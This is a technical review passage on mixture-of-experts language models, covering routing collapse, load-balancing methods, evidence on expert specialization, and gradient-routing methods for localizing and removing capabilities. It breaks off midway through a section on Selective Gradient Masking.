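If the target changes and the suppressed expert becomes the better one, the softmax slows its recovery in two ways. First, an expert with a 1% share contributes only 1% of the output, so changing its score hardly affects the loss, and the gradient on that score is small. Second, when the score does rise, such a small share increases only slightly.

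With two experts, let *x* be the suppressed expert's share, and suppose that moving share to it always reduces the loss at the same rate, 1. Gradient descent on the scores then gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2x^2(1-x)^2$$

This is about 640 times slower at *x* = 0.01 than at *x* = 0.5. Solving the equation gives the time the expert needs to recover to a half share, and the table compares this time with the times under two other rules.

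| How the share changes | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the scores, 2*x*²(1−*x*)² | 54 | 506 |
| Replicator rule, *x*(1−*x*) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Shares adjusted directly, ½ | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An expert with a share ten times smaller takes almost ten times as long to recover under gradient descent on the scores, but only 2.3 units of time longer under the replicator rule. Li and colleagues' model uses the replicator rule, so it makes recovery look much easier than it is under plain gradient descent. It also makes the last stage of collapse look too fast, because the same factors slow the leader's final gains under plain gradient descent. Adam rescales small gradients, so recovery times in large models probably lie between the first two rows.

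With more than two experts, Xu and colleagues found a second force:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda+x\,(1+\|w\|^2)\,\Delta\Big]$$

Here *w* is how the rivals divide the remaining share, and Δ is the suppressed expert's advantage over their average. Λ is positive when the largest rivals are doing worst. Then the dominant experts' scores fall and every other expert gains, including the suppressed one. If Λ stays clearly positive, the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/*x*, so a suppressed expert can return fairly quickly if a dominant one starts to fail. If Λ is negative, the suppressed expert can lose share even though it is better than its average rival.

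Top-*k* selection makes recovery even harder, because an expert loses even this weak signal on every token that goes to other experts. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores before selection, so that a lower-scoring expert is occasionally chosen.

### Why the concentration lasts but is never total

Xu and colleagues proved that if the experts also learn, rather than staying fixed as assumed so far, no expert's share reaches zero, however slowly the experts learn. The experts gradually learn the right answer, so the error shrinks exponentially, and the router's updates shrink with it. The shares therefore settle while all of them are still positive. But if the experts learn slowly enough compared with the router, the losing experts' shares can fall below any given positive level before they settle.

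A positive share may still be too small to matter. In one of the paper's examples, three experts start with equal shares. If they learn at a tenth of the router's speed, the proof guarantees each a final share of only about 10<sup>−37</sup>. The real share may be much larger, but the theorem does not guarantee that a suppressed expert becomes useful again. Each expert's updates are also proportional to its share, so an expert with a tiny share learns very little.

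These results assume a single target for all inputs, expert outputs that training can change freely, and no top-*k* choice.

### Recovery in a real Transformer

Xu and colleagues also tested part of this account in a six-layer Transformer trained on news articles without load balancing. Each layer had eight experts, two of which processed each token. After about 30,000 steps, they picked one of the less-used experts in each of the four middle layers and suppressed it for 1,024 steps. They then set its average router probability to between 0.5% and 4%.

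From there they trained two copies with identical starting parameters on the same data in the same order. One copy trained normally. In the other, they replaced the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a heavily used competing expert with the average of the two on one class of article, which removed the training signal that distinguished the two experts on that class. They checked every 64 steps and counted an expert as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks.

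| Setting | Mean steps to recovery, normal | Mean steps, signal removed | Delay (95% interval) | Recovered by step 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on tokens per expert | 796.25 | 840.50 | 44.25 (31.25 to 57.50) | 45% normal, 36% removed |
| Limit on tokens per expert | 810.50 | 869.50 | 59.00 (39.50 to 81.00) | 41% normal, 32% removed |

The delay is real but small, about 6% without the limit and 7% with it. The averages count experts that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 as recovering at that step, so the true averages are higher. The starting probability mattered much more. In normal training without the limit, 86% of the experts that started at 4% recovered, compared with 11% of those that started at 0.5%, though the first group also needed a smaller increase to recover.

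The experiment is good evidence that the removed signal helps suppressed experts recover. It doesn't test the recovery times in the theory, and the researchers chose their summary measure after the fact. They also didn't test the effect of removing an equally large but irrelevant part of the gradient, so some of the delay could come from any disturbance to the router.

### Routers and experts learn the same directions

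The effects of the loop can also be seen in the weights. The router has a row of weights for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each weight in the row by the matching number in the token's vector, *x*, and adds up the results. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the gradient for the row is *x* times a single number. The gradient for the input weights of each neuron in the chosen expert is also *x* times a single number. Both sets of weights therefore accumulate the same tokens, although in different proportions. Experts outside the top *k* get neither update.

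As a result, a token that resembles an expert's past tokens should get a higher router score and a stronger response inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues found this pattern in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a Qwen3 model, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles.

They then tested whether the experts use the shared direction. In OLMoE, they kept the choice of experts fixed and deleted the router's direction from the chosen experts' inputs, one layer at a time. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from deleting other directions taken from the same experts' weights. The router's score therefore gives some information about what happens inside the expert, which is useful for monitoring the expert.

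### The auxiliary loss

The oldest of the common remedies is a penalty on uneven use, known as an auxiliary loss. The usual form is

$$L_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i\,P_i$$

where *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of token assignments that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the router's average probability for that expert. Suppose four experts get 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tokens, with average probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The penalty is 4 × (0.385 + 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.015) = 1.72. With perfectly even use it would be 1.

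The token fraction comes from a yes-or-no choice, so it has no useful gradient. The average probability does, and the penalty's gradient with respect to it is proportional to *f<sub>i</sub>*. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers the busiest expert's scores the most, which breaks the loop where better performance would raise an expert's score. Designers multiply the penalty by a small coefficient before adding it to the main loss because, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains, a large coefficient can harm the main task when balance conflicts with specialization.

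Different penalties can give different results. Shazeer and colleagues penalized differences in "importance", the sum of the weights the router gives each expert. They found that experts with equal importance could still receive unequal numbers of tokens, since one might get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones, so they added a second penalty on differences in token counts. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compared penalties in image models with eight experts. The formula above kept several experts active, the importance penalty left about three dominant, and an entropy-based penalty led to the worst collapse.

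The auxiliary loss also interferes with the alignment between routers and experts. *P<sub>i</sub>* depends on the scores of all the experts, so every token now changes every row of the router, including the rows of experts that never process it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with an auxiliary loss and the other with a method that sends no balancing gradients to the router. They compared the rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the three layers they measured, the average similarity was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. (The first model also had a second penalty that keeps scores from growing too large, so the balancing loss may not explain the whole difference.)

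Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart. But some of the similarity between the router's rows may be harmless. If every row contains the same component, that component adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect which experts are chosen. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) proves that in a simplified router trained only to balance its load, every row ends up with the same component along a direction common to all tokens. According to the paper, this effect should be weaker in real training.

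### Adjusting a bias for each expert

The main alternative, which DeepSeek uses, leaves the loss alone. Each expert has an adjustable number, its bias *b<sub>i</sub>*, which the router adds to the expert's score only when it makes the top-*k* choice. After each step, the training program updates the bias:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+u\cdot\text{sign}\!\left(\tfrac1N-f_i\right)$$

Each step adds *u* to the scores of experts that got less than their fair share of tokens and subtracts *u* from the scores of those that got more. If *u* is 0.001 and an idle expert's scores are 0.5 below those of a busy one, the gap closes after 250 steps. The idle expert then starts to get tokens and can improve.

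This breaks the loop at the step where the router selects experts. The busy expert may still have the higher score, and when the router selects both experts, the busy one still has the larger weight in the output.

In experiments by Ahrac and colleagues, the bias method balanced load across experts much better than the auxiliary loss did, and its predictions were slightly better. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average.

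| Method | Training perplexity | Excess load of busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Bias | 15.01 | 8% |
| Bias plus a penalty within each text | 15.03 | 10% |
| Bias plus running averages instead of learned router weights | 15.40 | 4% |

In the last method, the router has no weights to learn. It compares each token with a running average of the tokens each expert has already processed. This works almost as well, which suggests that much of what a router learns is a summary of the tokens previously sent to each expert. The method did worst on rare tokens. All four runs used the same small model design, so the ranking may not hold at larger scales.

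The two main remedies also differ in how easily they can be undone. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) compared them in models trained further on text from a single domain. The bias methods spread that domain evenly over the experts, and the routing lost about half of the information it carried. Setting the biases to zero recovered more than half of the lost information and also improved the models' predictions. The auxiliary loss did its damage in the weights, so it could not be reversed in this way.

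Neither remedy is reliable at high learning rates. In *ID Balancing* (2026), which tested models with 768 experts, the bias method allowed a large spike in overload early in training. Raising the auxiliary loss's coefficient made balance and predictions worse. According to the paper, DeepSeek's method also freezes the biases later in training, after which the loads can drift as the data changes.

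A newer version, quantile balancing, replaces the small steps with a direct calculation. If a model has 64 experts and uses 8 per token, each expert's fair share is 12.5% of the tokens. The method calculates how far each token is from qualifying for a given expert, then sets that expert's bias so that about 12.5% of tokens qualify. According to *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), this needs neither an auxiliary loss nor a step size. However, each computer in a large cluster sees only some of the tokens, and averaging the biases calculated on each computer generally doesn't give the right bias for all the tokens. The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI avoids this problem by combining counts from all the computers.

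### Capacity limits and expert choice

A capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert can process in one batch. Following *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, the limit for a batch of *T* tokens is

$$B=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{C\,k\,T}{N}\right)$$

where *C* is the slack allowed above an even split. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and *C* = 1.25, each expert can take 320 tokens. If the router sends 500 to one of them, it doesn't process the other 180.

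The capacity limit stops a leading expert's training signal from growing, but it does little to train idle experts, because the surplus tokens don't automatically go to them. In Xu and colleagues' Transformer, which had no other balancing, a limit with *C* = 1.25 dropped about 35% of all assignments. Designers therefore usually combine a capacity limit with an auxiliary loss.

With expert choice, experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens until it is full, so every expert gets the same number and none can build a lead in traffic. But some tokens may get many experts and others none. An expert also has to compare a whole batch of tokens before choosing, which is awkward for a model that writes one token at a time. *Self-Routing* (2026) tested the method in a small language model with eight experts. The validation loss was 2.818,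 against 2.821 with an auxiliary loss and 2.842 with no balancing, and results on other tasks were mixed. According to *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), most models still let tokens choose experts.

### What recent large models use

Recent large models mostly rely on biases to balance their experts and keep a weak penalty as a backup. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a bias for each expert plus a slight penalty on extreme imbalance within a single text. DeepSeek-V3 used the same combination, so it did have a balancing loss, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

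The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe, in which the bias moves by 0.001 per step and the penalty within each text has a coefficient of 0.0005. The developers consider this coefficient relatively high, and chose it to keep the experts balanced on data unlike the main training data. They also keep the bias step fixed at first and then gradually shrink it to zero, because they think constant corrections do harm once the routing has settled. They report that this made routing much more stable.

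Other developers have switched to quantile methods, including Moonshot AI for its 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that fixed bias steps are hard to tune with nearly a thousand experts because small steps adapt too slowly and large ones make the load swing back and forth. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a version with no capacity limit in which each expert has its own threshold, so harder tokens can use more experts than easy ones.

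All these methods control how much work each expert gets, which is separate from whether the experts specialize. Part of the aim is to keep the hardware busy. DeepSeek-V2, for example, also balanced the load between devices, and a device that holds several experts can be fully used even if those experts are not equally busy.

DeepSeek-V4 avoids the problem altogether in its first few layers by using a fixed formula to assign tokens to experts. The formula depends only on the token's vocabulary ID, so the same token always goes to the same experts. Because these layers don't learn which experts to choose, an expert cannot gain more tokens by performing better.

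## Whether evenly used experts are also specialized experts

The invented example below compares three routers that each divide 100 chemistry tokens and 100 cookery tokens between two experts.

| Router | Chemistry tokens to experts 1 and 2 | Cookery tokens to experts 1 and 2 | Evenness (*U*) | Purity | Information about subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
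| Sorts fully by subject | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| Sorts partly by subject | 60, 40 | 0, 100 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.40 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the subject. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The random router is perfectly even, but knowing that a token went to expert 1 still leaves only a 50% chance of guessing its subject. The third router is less even but much more informative. A balancing penalty is the same for the first two routers, because both give each expert 100 tokens.

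Purity can mislead too. If 90% of the text were about cooking, the random router would have a purity of 0.9 without sorting anything, though the mutual information would still be zero.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

To reward specialization, a training objective has to depend on which examples share an expert. Li and colleagues, who also proposed the replicator model of collapse, built such an objective from gradients. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, one update to an expert helps with both. If they point in opposite directions, the updates cancel out. Gradient-aligned routing trains the router to increase

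$$A=\sum_k\frac{\|G_k\|^2}{d_k}\qquad\quad G_k=\sum_m p_{mk}\,g_m\qquad\quad d_k=\sum_m p_{mk}$$

where *g<sub>m</sub>* is the gradient from a small group of examples *m*, and *p<sub>mk</sub>* is the share of that group that the router gives to expert *k*. *G<sub>k</sub>* is therefore the sum of the gradients assigned to expert *k*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the expert's load. (In practice, a tiny constant added to *d<sub>k</sub>* prevents division by zero.)

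Without the division by load, the objective would reward collapse. Ten identical gradients of length 1 would score 10² = 100 if one expert received them all, but only 5² + 5² = 50 if two experts shared them equally. With the division, both arrangements score 10.

Li and colleagues give an example with three gradients of length 1 and two experts. The cosine similarity is 0.9 for the first two gradients and 0.2 for each of the other pairs. If the first two share an expert, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Dividing by a load of 2 gives 1.9, and the third gradient adds 1, for a total of 2.9. For each of the other two groupings, the total is 2.2. An earlier method penalizes the router only when a gradient conflicts with the average of its expert's gradients. No two of these gradients conflict, so that method would penalize none of the three groupings.

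The new objective affects only the router, while the ordinary task loss trains the whole model. The router doesn't receive the name of the task. But the researchers computed each gradient from up to eight examples of a single task, so the method as tested needs data already sorted by task.

They tested it on five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks each, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models had eight experts, four of which processed each input, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. In one setting, they trained the whole of RoBERTa, a language model, with experts in its final classification stage. Gradient-aligned routing raised average accuracy from 79.0% with the task loss alone to 80.1%, a gain of 1.07 percentage points (95% interval 0.70 to 1.43). In another setting, they froze DeBERTa and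 Qwen3-1.7B and trained small added modules as experts. The gain there was 1.10 points (0.66 to 1.53).

The table shows results for the frozen models. Purity here is the share of an expert's total gradient length that comes from its largest task, averaged over the experts. An expert counts as in use if it gets at least half of an equal share of the load.

| Training method | Accuracy | Variance of load | Purity | Experts in use |
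|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 0.44 | 52% |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.0% | 0.015 | 0.56 | 62% |
| Balancing penalty, whole batch | 75.6% | 0.010 | 0.44 | 73% |
| Balancing penalty, small batches | 75.7% | 0.008 | 0.44 | 75% |
| Conflict penalty | 74.4% | 0.001 | 0.42 | 97% |

The balancing penalties cut the variance of the load by two-thirds or more, but hardly changed purity and didn't improve accuracy. The conflict penalty, the earlier method, spread the load most evenly but had the lowest accuracy and purity in the table.

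It is less clear that higher purity caused the gain in accuracy. Two of the ten combinations of model and mixture, both with Qwen3-1.7B, accounted for 69% of the increase in purity. In the other eight, purity rose by only 0.05 on average, but accuracy still rose by 1.20 points. With RoBERTa, this kind of purity didn't change detectably, although the choice of expert became more closely associated with the task.

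A high purity may also mean only that one task has the largest gradients in every expert, in which case the experts haven't specialized in different tasks. In one seven-task mixture, purity was between 0.55 and 0.57 on both frozen models under six of the seven methods tested, no matter how evenly they spread the load.

Gradient-aligned routing was more clearly effective at preventing collapse. When the router could choose only one expert per example, RoBERTa trained on the task loss alone ended with the load concentrated on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with 1 of 25 with gradient-aligned routing. All these experiments fine-tuned existing models on English classification tasks, so they don't show what the method would do when training a large language model from scratch.

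### Whether using more experts helps

In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) spread a router's choices over more experts and found no detectable gain in accuracy. Their model had seven experts and classified recorded utterances as angry, sad, neutral or excited from text, sound and motion-capture data. One version combined the three signals with learned weights. The other first used attention to add information from the other two signals to each one. Neither version used a balancing penalty.

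They measured the effective number of experts for each input as

$$E_{\text{eff}}=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_k\ln w_k\Big)$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the router's weight for expert *k*. Two experts with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. The average over test inputs rose from 1.88 in the first version to 3.25 in the second. Accuracy was 66.5% and 67.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs (p = 0.65). The most collapsed run of the first version was also its most accurate, at 71.6%.

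Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts weren't learning complementary skills, and that dividing a small amount of data among more of them left each with too little. This explanation is plausible because the training set had only 3,838 utterances, but they didn't test it by removing or swapping experts.

The experiment could not have detected a gain as small as the 1.1 points from gradient-aligned routing, because the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −4.7 to +7.3 points. Attention also changed the experts' inputs and added parameters, so the two versions differed in more than routing.

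The effective number of experts also doesn't measure specialization. A router that sent every angry utterance to one expert and every sad one to another, with full weight each time, would be specialized but have an effective number of 1. Better evidence comes from one pair of runs, in which a single expert dominated three of the four emotions in the first version, while three experts shared the four emotions in the second. But the more varied routing didn't clearly make the model better at its task.

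### Subjects, syntax or operations

Researchers disagree about what the experts in large language models learn. Some studies, including those of OLMoE and DeepSeek's models, describe experts that specialize in broad subjects. Others, including those of Mixtral and OpenMoE, find that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that both accounts are incomplete and that experts carry out narrow operations. The answer matters for control because an operator could limit what a model can do in biology by restricting a biology expert, but not by restricting an expert that recognizes commas.

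Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, present evidence against the idea that experts specialize by subject. They ran questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the subjects into nine domains and averaged the router's probabilities at the last token of each question. They then compared the top experts for each pair of domains, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was 0.87 in all three models, so most domains had nearly the same top experts.

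They call the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee". To choose its members, they kept experts that were among the top *k* in more than 80% of domains, then selected every one that no other beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank across domains. In the layers they highlight, committees of two to five experts took between 30% and 70.5% of the routing probability. The highest figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, even though that model has two extra experts that process every token and are supposed to free the others to specialize.

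According to Wang and colleagues, the committee handles grammar and reasoning, while other experts hold subject knowledge. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. This supports the claim about grammar, but sending "suppose" to an expert is weak evidence that the expert handles reasoning.

The researchers also removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and let the other experts take over its share. The proportion of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when they removed it from an early layer, to 9% for a middle layer and to 3% for a late one. In more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. They did not compare this with removing other experts at random, so the test shows that the committee matters, but not that removing it does more harm than removing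 other experts.

Measuring only the last token may exaggerate the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, and the router would tend to send similar endings to similar experts. Committee membership also depends on how many experts the router chooses. Reducing this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6 left only 39% of the original members, and reducing it to 4 left only 17%.

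Herbst and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. Across 12 models, probes worked better on experts than on ordinary dense layers. The difference was largest for single-neuron probes, many of which were nearly perfect on experts. OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time also had neurons that corresponded more cleanly to single concepts.

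The comparison favours experts in two ways, though. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 48 × 128 = 6,144 candidates for each concept, while a dense model had one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. The results show that a clean neuron for a concept often exists somewhere in the model, but not that a typical neuron is clean.

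They then labelled hundreds of whole experts. One language model read passages in which an expert was highly active and proposed a description, and another model tested the description on new passages. The descriptions were of narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics. In routing data, an expert like that could easily be mistaken for a mathematics specialist, but removing it would probably damage the formatting of equations and not the model's algebra.

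### Different neurons inside the same expert

An expert may also contain neurons that serve different subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron's importance for a body of text as

$$I=\|w\|\sqrt{\sum_t\big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

Here *p(t)* is the router's weight for the neuron's expert on token *t*, or zero if the router didn't choose that expert. The neuron's activity is *a(t)*, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of its output weight vector. A neuron scores highly if it makes large contributions to the layer's output.

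Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models and nine kinds of text, including chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each kind, they listed the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Lists from two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different kinds. Random lists would share about 6%.

Neurons that appeared on the list for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For a given kind of text, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons. The router also tended to send that kind of text to those experts, with a typical correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the model. Routing data is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to where the neurons for a kind of text are.

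Subjects differ both in the experts they use and in the neurons they use within an expert. Zhou and colleagues calculated the largest possible overlap between two subjects' lists of leading neurons, given how many neurons each expert contributes to each list. If subjects differed only in which experts they use, the actual overlap would match this maximum. The actual overlap was 16% against a maximum of 29% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 24% against a maximum of 40% for OLMoE.

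The researchers also checked whether vocabulary explained the differences. Only 6 to 11 token types appeared in every sample of text. When they scored neurons on those tokens alone, different subjects had more neurons in common, so vocabulary did explain some of the differences. But the gap between same-subject and different-subject overlap kept 74% to 91% of its size, so even the most common tokens activate different neurons depending on the subject.

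A pruning experiment gives some evidence that these neurons matter for performance. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons from the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those with the highest scores. The pruned model solved 4% of the problems in a coding test when the scores were based on eleven kinds of text, and 67% when they were based on only the five kinds that involve writing answers. However, the second version kept only 70% of its original performance on average across all tests, so coding was far from cleanly separated from other abilities.

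### Whether the findings can all hold

Much of the dispute arises because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured the router's preferences, Herbst and colleagues examined what makes an expert active, and Zhou and colleagues measured the contributions of individual neurons. An expert could rank highly in every subject, perform a narrow operation, and still use partly different neurons for medicine and code. The evidence on shared tokens also suggests that both vocabulary and subject affect which parts of the model are important.

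The standing committee is the hardest finding to reconcile with the others, because two of the models in that study, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also appear in the neuron study. If every subject relied on the same experts to the same extent, the maximum overlap in neurons would be 100%, not 29% or 40%. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues used every token in the neuron study, while the committee study used only the last. They also compared more varied text, including Chinese and code, while the MMLU domains in the committee study all consist of English exam questions. Repeating the committee analysis on every token of the more varied text would show how much of the committee remains.

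Wang and colleagues think the less-used experts hold subject knowledge, while Herbst and colleagues think they perform narrow operations. Labels and routing patterns can't settle this, since an operation may occur mostly in one subject. Removing one of these experts and then testing knowledge and formatting separately would be more informative.

### Roles that change with training

Experts can also appear to specialize in a language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz et al., 2026) compared how two models route Hebrew and English versions of the same passages, so the subject stayed constant. In the last layers, Hebrew tokens went mostly to a few experts, while English tokens were spread more widely. Japanese showed a similar pattern to Hebrew.

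Bar Joseph and colleagues then continued pre-training on a mixture of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. This spread Hebrew over more experts and shifted both languages towards shared ones. The models also did better on benchmarks, though the extra Hebrew text alone could have caused that. An expert that looks like a Hebrew specialist may therefore reflect a shortage of Hebrew training data, and it may lose that role once the model is trained on more.

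Routing can also stay stable while the contents of experts change. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints from OLMoE's pre-training and found a typical correlation of 0.99 between rankings of experts by importance and 0.94 between rankings of neurons. The small changes added up, so the correlation between the first and last neuron rankings was only 0.34. Late preference training changed the rankings very little. Someone who labels experts during pre-training should therefore check the labels again at the end, even if the routing looks the same.

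### What routing records can show

A routing record lists which experts processed each token and with what weights. With top-*k* routing, an operator can therefore use it to prove that an expert played no part in a conversation. An operator who restricts an expert to vetted biologists can use the record to check that the restriction worked. But the operator can't tell from the record whether other users received dangerous biological information, because other experts or the layers that all tokens share might have supplied it.

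Routing records are also useful for choosing which experts to examine first. An expert whose traffic rises sharply on questions about viruses is a sensible place to start. The overseer should check what share of all virus tokens the expert processes, as well as its purity. Suppose an expert receives 1,000 tokens and 940 of them concern viruses. Its purity is 0.94, but if the text contains 20,000 virus tokens, the expert processed fewer than 5% of them.

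An expert may receive tokens but add almost nothing, so only an intervention such as ablation can show whether the model depends on it. The test should compare removing that expert with removing others that receive a similar number of tokens, because some experts are so heavily used that a model fails without them, whatever their specialty. Experts that designers assign to a subject in advance also need this test.

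How the experimenter removes the expert also affects the result. Setting its output to zero after the router has chosen it measures what the expert was contributing, because no other expert takes its place. Removing it before the router chooses lets the next-ranked expert step in, which is closer to what would happen if a company deleted the expert before release. If the model fails virus questions in the first test but not in the second, it was using that expert but had a substitute available.

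## Training a capability into a chosen region by masking gradients

In the networks described so far, random starting weights, the data or a router determined which component came to handle a task. With gradient routing, the developer chooses the component in advance by controlling which parameters each training example can change. For instance, the developer might let text about viruses update only a few hundred chosen neurons, then delete those neurons before releasing the model, without having to search the finished model for the capability.

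### Expand, route and ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards, so the gradient at each point in the network depends on the gradients at the later points that use its output. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a mask weight, α:

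$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *v* is the output at one point, and the sum covers every later point *u* that uses *v* directly. The tildes mark gradients that the masks may have altered. A mask weight of 1 leaves a contribution unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it. The developer can choose different weights for each example. The masks don't affect the forward calculation, so the model's output for an example stays the same.

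In the original method for removing a capability, the developer first adds neurons with random weights to some layers of the network. The developer then trains the network from scratch, blocking or reversing the forget data's gradients in the original neurons of those layers to route that data to the added neurons. Retain data trains the whole network as usual. Finally, the developer ablates the added neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on retain data to repair the damage.

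Suppose a toy network has an original neuron with weight *a* and an added neuron with weight *b*. Each neuron receives an input of 1, and the network's output is *a* + *b*. Both weights start at 0.1, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.5. The error is 0.8, so an ordinary step adds 0.4 to each weight. The table shows one step from the same starting weights for each kind of example.

| Example | Mask weight on original neuron | New *a* | New *b* | Output after deleting the added neuron |
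|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forget | −0.75 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The original neuron learns nothing from the forget example when the mask weight is 0, and moves away from the right answer when the weight is −0.75. The added neuron learns half of the answer to the retain example, and deleting that neuron later removes that half, which is a weakness of the recipe.

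Cloud and colleagues used the −0.75 setting in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about 20% of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set the mask for each word by how typical it was of the forget stories. "Tree" got the full −0.75, while the network trained almost normally on "mom".

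The method localized the topic, and the masks were responsible, because deleting the same added neurons from a control model trained without masks made almost no difference. But performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of data routed. After adjusting for this general damage, the method was also no harder to reverse, when every forget story was labelled, than RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal response to forget data. A model that had never trained on the tree stories was the hardest to retrain.

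With negative mask weights, the original neurons might learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to compensate. Any drop in performance after deleting the added neurons would then come from the original neurons suppressing the word rather than from missing knowledge. Preliminary measurements count against this explanation. The ablated model did better on the routed words in tree stories than a model that never saw those stories, though it did worse on the other words.

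A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, showed the same mixture of localization and damage. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two virology examples to try to restore what it had lost. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Some virology knowledge was probably gone, but training on two examples is a weak test of whether the model could relearn it.

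### Selective Gradient Masking

A later variant, Selective Gradient Masking, does less damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). The method reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) in every layer as the forget region. The training data falls into three groups.

| Data | Forget region during the calculation | What learns |
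|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | On | Only the region |
| Labelled retain | Off | Only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled | On | Everything |

Switching the region off on retain data trains the rest of the network to work without it. In the toy example, this lowers the output for the retain example from 0.2 to 0.1, so the error is 0.9. The training step raises *a* to 0.55 and does not change *b*. Because *b* was already off for this example during training, deleting it later does not increase the error.

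The other change is to mask the gradients of parameters instead of the gradients of activations, which are the neurons' outputs. To see why this matters, take a neuron with activation *z*, input weights *w* and output weights *v*, and let *g* be the gradient at the layer's output. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=z\,g\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=v\cdot g$$

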